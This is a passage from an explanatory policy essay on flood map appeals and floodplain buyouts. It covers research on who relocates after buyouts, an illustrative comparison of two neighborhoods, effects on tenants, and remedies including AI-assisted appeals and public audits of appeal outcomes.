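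Some of these families would have moved anyway. In *Migration due to floodplain buyouts mimics general post-disaster migration patterns*, Schwaller, BenDor and colleagues compared 267 buyout participants with 948 people who moved after the same storm without a buyout, and found that the moves looked alike. In *Does government-assisted relocation help households*, Young (2026) compared participants nationwide with neighbors in the same ZIP code and flood zone. Five years after approval, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to have moved. Soon after approval, they were 13 points more likely to live outside the flood zone, but after 15 years the gap was about 5 points because neighbors had been leaving too.

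In tracts where at least half the residents were Black, a buyout raised the chance of moving by only 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points where fewer than a fifth were. The average payment was $40,583 in heavily Black tracts and $93,977 in heavily white ones, and Young suggests that the smaller payment was often not enough to buy a comparable home on safer ground. The study's main weaknesses are that Young found fewer than half of the buyout addresses in the residential records and could not see how badly each home had flooded. Families with the worst damage are more likely both to sell and to look for high ground, so flood damage may explain some of the effect attributed to the buyouts.

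### Hazard, forecast error and access

Two neighborhoods can fare differently because their flood risks differ, because the map is less accurate for one, or because residents of one appeal more. Invented figures for two neighborhoods of 1,000 houses each show how to separate these causes. For simplicity, the map in this example includes every house at risk.

| | Northside | Southside | What the row measures |
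|---|---|---|---|
| Houses really in the 1-percent floodplain | 200 | 500 | Hazard |
| Safe houses that the map puts in the zone | 40 of 800 | 75 of 500 | Forecast error |
| Owners of those houses who appeal | 30 | 15 | Access |
| Appeals they win | 24 | 12 | Fairness of the reviewers |
| Safe houses still in the zone afterwards | 16 | 63 | All of these together |

The map puts 24 percent of Northside and 57.5 percent of Southside in the zone. Most of that gap reflects a real difference in danger. Reviewers treat the two places alike, granting 80 percent of appeals in each. But appeals correct 60 percent of the mistakes in Northside and only 16 percent in Southside, a difference that would not show if the agency published only its success rates.

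If Southside's owners appealed as often as Northside's, 45 would win and 30 safe houses would remain in the zone. If the map also wrongly included only 5 percent of Southside's safe houses, as it does in Northside, 10 would remain after appeals. Measured in that order, access to appeals accounts for 33 of the 63 houses and forecast error for 20. If the map were corrected first, it would wrongly include 25 houses. At Southside's current appeal rate, 4 owners would win and 21 houses would remain, so error would account for 42 and access for 11. The results differ because poor access does more harm when there are more mistakes to correct. No single split is right, so an auditor should publish both.

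A county needs data other than appeals to estimate how many houses the map wrongly includes. It can survey a random sample of houses, whether or not the owners complained. It should sample on both sides of the line, because looking only inside the zone can mislead. Of the houses in the zone, 17 percent of Northside's and 13 percent of Southside's are there by mistake, so the map seems to treat Southside better. But a safe house in Southside is three times as likely as one in Northside to be wrongly included. Surveys outside the line also find houses that the map wrongly leaves out.

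A county can directly test whether the cost of a survey keeps owners from appealing by offering free surveys to a randomly chosen half of them. If many more of those owners appeal and still win 80 percent of the time, the cost had been keeping out people with good cases. If the success rate falls sharply, most of the owners who hadn't appealed had no case.

With scores about people, reviewers can re-examine a random sample of files without knowing who complained. This finds wrong entries but not wrong predictions.

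### When a win costs somebody else

Some appeals only shift a cost to people who did not appeal. Suppose a district must raise $1 million a year in property tax from homes assessed at $100 million, a rate of 1 percent. Owners of the most expensive homes, assessed at $20 million in total, win reductions of 15 percent, which cuts the district's total to $97 million and raises the rate to about 1.03 percent. The owner of a $100,000 home who never appealed now pays $1,031 instead of $1,000. A flood map amendment can also shift losses, though less directly, when an owner raises land with fill and pushes water towards the neighbors.

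Flood risk can also pass to a buyer. Elliott and Banerjee (2025) report in *FEMA buyouts vs. risky real estate* that most people who leave buyout areas sell their homes to someone else. If the seller had won a map amendment, the buyer's bank need not require flood insurance, and the buyer may never ask about floods. Weill estimates that for every five homes removed from the flood zone, one household drops its flood insurance.

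Tenants rarely make these decisions. Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, let "any owner or lessee" appeal a proposed flood height, and the map amendment rule, as published on FindLaw, is just as broad. But the insurance requirement falls on the landlord, so a tenant has little reason to pay a surveyor. In a voluntary buyout, the tenant's home is at stake, but only the owner's consent is required. People who own a mobile home and rent the land under it are in the same position.

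Nguyen (2023), in *Evaluating tenant relocation outcomes from flood-related voluntary property buyouts*, followed 245 tenant households that buyouts displaced. Most moved a short distance and more than 70 percent reduced their exposure to floods, but nearly 10 percent still lived in flood-prone areas. Nobody knows how many tenant households buyouts have displaced in total. In the records that Mach and colleagues used, the type of residency is missing for 54 percent of purchases. Rentals make up 5 percent of all purchases and 11 percent of those with a recorded type.

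### Remedies

If owners have to apply for free surveys, many of the surveys will go to people in places like Northside, who already know about appeals. A county can instead use its own data to find and review borderline houses without waiting for an appeal. Surveying all 575 Southside houses in the zone at $600 each would cost $345,000. If the county surveyed only the 150 whose ground is closest to the flood height, and they included 60 of the 75 mistakes, it would spend $90,000, or $1,500 for each mistake found. The owners of the other 15 houses, where the terrain data are badly wrong, would still need to appeal and would need help doing so. For a risk score, a lawyer or caseworker could similarly check every file just above the cut-off before anyone acts.

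Another remedy is to extend a successful appeal to everyone affected by the same error. Suppose 8 of Southside's 12 successful appeals trace back to one flight that recorded the ground 2 feet too low. The agency should correct the records for every house under that flight path, without requiring owners to apply. This works only if reviewers record the cause of each error as well as the outcome of the appeal.

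Owners of homes that the map wrongly leaves out save money by staying quiet, so someone else needs to appeal. A public advocate with access to the model files and a budget for surveys could do so. Weill estimates that correcting the maps would be worth more than $20 billion a year, mostly to wealthy, majority-white neighborhoods, although omissions are more likely in Black and Hispanic ones. The advocate would therefore need clear instructions on whether to prioritize areas where corrections are worth the most or areas where errors are most common. Some residents would resent an advocate who brings them an insurance bill, so it may be wiser to start with warning letters.

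Child protection could use a similar advocate, because a child can't appeal a low score that leaves them in danger. Bail hearings don't need one, since prosecutors already argue that the court is underestimating the risk.

A rule could stop a government from completing a purchase until each tenant has somewhere safe to move. According to Local Housing Solutions' *Floodplain buyouts*, federal guidelines make it hard for buyout programs to support renters, but several local programs have found ways to reach more of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Floodplain Buyouts* describes another option, in which the government buys a home before a flood and rents it back to the owner or tenant for as long as it stays habitable. This gives residents time to find another home but leaves them at risk of flooding until they move.

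### Whether AI makes appeals cheap

AI systems can draft an appeal letter in minutes and explain an engineering report to someone who has never read one. This helps people who didn't know the deadline, the right office or the difference between a measurement error and a bad method. But these systems don't survey the land, and without certified data FEMA will treat even a well-written letter as a comment.

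Rebuilding a model is harder. Zhang and Coston's experiment with child-welfare risk predictors suggests that AI helps most when the user already knows what to ask, and a statistician in a public defender's office is more likely to know that than a parent is.

An agency can help others rebuild its models correctly by publishing a small test case with each one that gives a set of inputs and the exact results they should produce. An engineer or AI agent who gets different results, as Palm Beach County's consultants did, can then look for the faulty setting before basing an argument on it.

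When appeals cost less to draft, reviewers can also receive more than they can handle. An office that decides 50 appeals a week clears 400 in eight weeks, but if 4,000 arrive, the last owner waits 80 weeks. For a flood map, the old version stays in force all that time. Charging a fee or requiring more credentials would reduce the number of appeals but mostly turn away people who couldn't afford to appeal before.

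The agency would do better to sort the appeals by objection. If the 4,000 letters contain 12 different complaints about the model, the agency needs to publish only 12 technical answers. A short form with fields for the disputed fact, the evidence and the result the person wants would separate those complaints from claims of errors about single houses. The agency could use AI for the sorting if a person reads every appeal the software would reject. Reviewers should expect some AI-drafted letters to cite rules that don't exist, and should not discard a valid survey because the attached letter is wrong.

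An agency can measure whether AI narrows the gap in access by comparing filing rates. If Southside's rate rises from 20 percent to 60 while Northside's rises from 75 to 80, AI has helped narrow the gap. If only Northside's rises, the tools have given another advantage to people who were already appealing.

### An audit of the appeals

An agency could publish these figures every year, with the number of cases behind each one.

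| Figure to publish | Pattern that signals trouble |
|---|---|
| Share of mistakes that appeals correct, by neighborhood, income, race, and owner or tenant, with mistakes estimated from a random check | One group gets most of its mistakes corrected and another gets few |
| Results at every stage, including courts and outside boards | The next stage often grants what the agency refused |
| Refusals because of missing paperwork, separate from refusals on the evidence | Most refusals are about paperwork |
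| Direction of each correction | Nearly all corrections lower the estimated risk |
| Cause of each proven mistake, and how many similar cases the agency then checked | The same cause recurs and nobody checks the other cases |
| Time to a decision, and what happened to the person meanwhile | People lose the home or stay in jail before the decision |
| Where displaced owners and tenants live five years later | Many blank entries, or many people back in a flood zone |

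The agency needs results from later stages because its own files can miss appeals. In Cook County, the assessor's file leaves out owners who go straight to the Board of Review, and each year the board reduces the assessments of about 4 percent of the parcels with no appeal to the assessor. The last row would be new for most American buyouts, since federal agencies usually don't track where households go, according to the Congressional Research Service.

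FEMA grants most requests to leave the flood zone, but that does not show how many other owners would win if they applied. The random check of cases that were never appealed measures this. If it finds few mistakes, the appeals process is reaching the people who need it. If it finds many, the agency should recheck those cases itself instead of waiting for appeals, and it should not take anyone's home or liberty based on that forecast until it has finished.
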